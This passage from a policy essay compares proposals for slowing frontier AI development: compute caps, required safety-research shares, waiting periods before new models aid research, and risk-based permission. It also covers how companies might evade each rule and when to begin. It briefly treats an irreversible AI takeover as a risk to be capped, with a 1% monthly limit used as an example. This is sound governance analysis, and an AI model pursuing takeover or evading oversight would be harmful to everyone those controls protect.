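Compliance is the weak point. Larsen and Dean want companies to publish their compute use every two weeks or so, along with descriptions of perhaps 30 projects chosen at random from the work they classed as harmless, and an outside auditor to verify both. They don't think this basic version would withstand the pressure to cheat during a real slowdown, but they believe auditors could keep the error to about 6% with extra measures. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, and all of it were hidden capabilities research, a company that reported using the permitted 15% would really be using 21%, two fifths more than allowed.

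The obvious ways to evade a cap are to label research as inference or to split one company into several. An auditor can catch some relabelling by subtracting customer use from the company's total, but only if the figure for customer use is accurate. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, also finds limits on inputs fairly easy to game, though he understands their popularity because they are simple to measure and agree on. A cap of the same size for every company also holds back only those large enough to reach it, so smaller competitors catch up.

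### Minimum shares for customers and safety

Other proposals set minimums for harmless uses. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues suggested that frontier companies spend at least 70% of their compute on serving outside customers and at least 25% on safety research that they publish. That leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. In an emergency, a government could raise the customer share to 100%. Companies would have to leave idle any chips not serving customers, so this would amount to a research pause. Officials could impose it with almost no preparation.

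Regulators would have trouble telling safety research from capabilities research, because many projects are both. The 25% rule avoids this problem by requiring a company to publish its code and results, apart from exceptions that an auditor approves. The company could still use the chips covered by the rule to make its models more capable, but it would pay for all of the work and its competitors would get the results free. One drawback is that companies may keep their best production methods out of the published work, which makes the safety research less relevant to the models people use. Lifland and his co-authors would start at about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies misused all of it, and raise the share once the rules were working.

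They assume that safety research would help capabilities about as much as another 5% of compute, so capabilities research would effectively get 10%. For a company that used 64% before, this is a 6.4-fold cut. Under the same assumptions that gave a factor of 3.2 for the 15% cap, the formula for cuts in research compute gives a slowdown of about 4.4 times. The overhang in chips is also larger. A company held to 5% could multiply its capabilities compute almost 13-fold if the minimums were lifted, though it would have to cut off most of its customers.

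Those customers are also the best way to evade the limits. An outside firm could use a company's model to produce training data and sell it back to the company. The proposal would therefore stop companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' conversations.

Compute for safety research could come from customers instead of capabilities research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares the two options. If it comes from customers, they get less service, but new capabilities arrive on the same dates as before, so there is nothing to catch up on afterwards. In Gan's baseline case, where development at full speed has a 75% chance of catastrophe, taking compute from customers and using most of it early lowers the chance to 51%. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research lowered it by at most one more percentage point.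 These results depend on how quickly extra compute produces useful knowledge about safety, which is largely guesswork. If safety research is limited more by time or good ideas than by chips, the case for slowing capabilities becomes much stronger.

### Keeping new models out of research

A rule can also restrict which models may help with research instead of limiting compute. Lifland and his co-authors proposed in August that companies use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants and Anthropic's 14-day trial are shorter versions of the same idea.

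As with a delayed pretraining run, the loss depends on how much the new model would have sped up research. A 60-day wait sets research back 10 days if the model would make research 20% faster, and 30 days if it would double the speed. These losses add up across models.

Lifland and Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, have both estimated the total. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.)

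| Wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |

The first two columns of delays are Lifland's medians, and the last is from Gould and Bostock. Both analyses used the AI Futures Model, so their agreement is not independent evidence. Lifland assumes that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, an assumption he calls generous.

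Gould and Bostock point out that the delays are short because the best model already in use is only slightly behind the new one. They conclude that the proposal wouldn't provide the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. Häggström (2026) is much harsher about the 14 days in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from dangerous AI. Even if each generation were delayed by the full 14 days, the total delay would be only 12 weeks.

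A longer wait would delay progress more in total, though perhaps less per day of waiting. In Gould and Bostock's results, each day of waiting causes 2.6 days of delay when the wait is 14 days and 2.1 when it is 60. If each day of a nine-month wait still caused between one and two days of delay, the wait would set progress back by 9 to 18 months. That rate is a guess, because nine months is well beyond the range they tested.

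Required waiting periods before deployment have little effect while AI contributes little to research and a large effect when it contributes a lot. Caps on research compute tend to add most of their time at lower levels of capability, when Lifland and his co-authors think extra time is less valuable. They add that people who doubt that AI will soon speed up its own development have less reason to object to a waiting period, since they expect it to change very little. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026), two members of the AI Futures Project, rate the two kinds of rule about equally, with a slight preference for caps. They would ideally combine them, because a cap slows progress immediately and a waiting period matters more later.

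A waiting period, unlike a training halt, limits how large the overhang can grow. If the rule ended suddenly, developers could start using the models they had been holding back, but those would be at most 90 days newer than the ones already in use, or nine months under the longer rule.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, describes how an auditor could check the wait. The developer saves a version of the model and sends the auditor its hash, a short code computed from the model's exact weights. It may then use that version only for safety testing until a set number of days has passed, starting at 10 and perhaps rising to 90. It may continue training the model in the meantime. annawang considered blocking that too, but decided that it would leave an overhang of unused methods and give developers a reason to submit fewer versions for testing.

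A developer might try to avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps, none of which looks like a new frontier model. annawang's rule compares each version with the last one that completed its wait, so small steps eventually add up to a model that has to wait. Policing what the models do is harder. Auditors would have to decide whether an AI agent's work counted as research on AI, and coding for a product can look much like coding for an experiment. If the rule covered only a developer's own models, the developer could also use a newer model released by a competitor.

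### Permission based on risk

All of these rules limit a proxy for danger. A government could instead limit the danger directly and let companies go as fast as they like while they stay under the limit. In August, Lifland et al. called this their best guess at the ideal system. Several independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate each company's risk for the coming period, and the government would use a weighted average of their estimates.

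Their example allows a risk that they acknowledge is enormous compared with what regulators accept elsewhere. The limit is about a 1% chance of an irreversible AI takeover per company per month, so three companies at that limit would together reach a 40% chance in about 17 months. US aviation rules, by contrast, allow a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours.

Risk-based permission helps with catch-up because each company can resume training as soon as it fixes its problem, so companies don't all start racing on the same date. It also rewards a company for choosing a safer design, even if that design needs ten times the compute. But a company that fails an assessment may continue its research, and it then accumulates unused methods as it would during a training-only pause. The length of the delay is impossible to predict because it depends on what the assessors find.

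By November the group had turned against starting this way. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) makes two main objections. The first is that a company can be dangerous without deploying a dangerous model, because thieves may take its methods and build one themselves. The second is that a rule that takes effect only when a model is judged dangerous may come too late.

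The second objection is that nobody yet knows how to show convincingly that a highly capable model is safe. Assessors would have to rely on loose judgement while companies pressed them to approve. Westover expects most models to pass, so that companies would carry on much as before but with official approval. Loose standards would also make it easier for officials to favour one company over another. Companies might also avoid tests in which their models could behave badly, and the public would learn less about what AI can do.

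Westover still wants a science of risk assessment, but with simpler restrictions in place while people develop it. The options include a six-month wait before new models may help with research, and a limit on research compute at zero or a tenth of its end-of-2026 level. This order seems right, because an auditor can count chips or days now, whereas a disputed estimate of a 1% risk would give a government weak grounds for stopping a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The capability thresholds that Amodei prefers have the same problem unless someone can define the matching safety improvements in advance.

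Leicht also recommends limiting inputs first, then setting safety standards, then limiting how fast capability may rise.

### When to start

The rising cap in the worked example lengthened the critical window only because the cap was in force when AI reached that window. Nobody will know exactly when that happens, so felipecalerof argues for restrictions that officials can tighten or loosen, starting before the window and continuing through it. He also expects preparation at any one level of capability to have diminishing returns, after which people learn more if AI advances a little. Staying at one level also gives thieves more time to steal the models and other developers more time to match them.

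He accepts that a full pause could be better in some cases, for example if the danger appears abruptly, with no useful warning signs, or if preparation takes so long that slower progress could never provide enough time. Many people who want an immediate pause believe at least one of these is true, so part of the disagreement over design is about how hard it is to make AI safe.

In a 2026 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers when to build superintelligence, based on the interests of people alive today, many of whom will die of conditions it might cure. He compares building it to a risky operation for a fatal illness. Under many of his assumptions, it is best to move quickly until the technology is nearly ready and then pause briefly before using it fully.

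Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. It might come so early that it looks pointless and makes people unwilling to pause again. Work could move underground, into military programmes or to less careful countries, and a government might need intrusive powers to prevent this. A temporary pause could become permanent, or it could end with an overhang and a burst of progress more dangerous than steady progress. During the pause, people would remain exposed to other dangers that better AI might have reduced.

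One reply is that most of these describe a pause that has failed. A successful pause would also stop improvements in chips and methods, and it would end when there was broad agreement to continue rather than on a set date. Such a pause would leave little overhang, but a government choosing a policy has to consider how likely it is to fail, and stopping that progress around the world is much harder than stopping large training runs. The reply is more persuasive about timing. A pause in 2023 may well have been too early, but that is a weak objection to one in 2026.

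Waiting to pause also risks never pausing at all. Lifland and his co-authors are confident that strong restrictions would be worthwhile by the time AI can fully automate software engineering, but they disagree about whether to impose them sooner. They warn that a government that plans to wait for this milestone may change its mind before AI reaches it. AI could also pass more dangerous milestones while the government is still trying to agree on whether it has reached this one. Westover adds that stopping now is better evidence of a company's intentions than promising to stop later, and that a last-minute pause would leave little time to negotiate with other countries.

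There may be little time to wait. In August, median estimates by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues for when software engineering would be fully automated ranged from 2027 to 2030. By November, according to their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), they all expected AI to be able to take over AI research in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed it down. If they are right, a risk assessment system that takes two years to build would come too late, and even the three-year cap in the example would need to start almost immediately.

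A government can limit the harm from a wrong guess by starting with a weak rule. Lifland and his co-authors suggest a trial in which companies use 5% to 20% of their compute for published safety research, which would delay progress only a little but teach auditors how to check those figures. felipecalerof sees the appeal of tightening a mild rule later, but also a danger that officials with the power to slow AI will use it when another policy would work better. Leicht thinks officials will probably try to slow AI anyway once the speed of progress frightens them. If they have no tested design, he expects them to do something cruder, such as shutting down a laboratory or banning new models.
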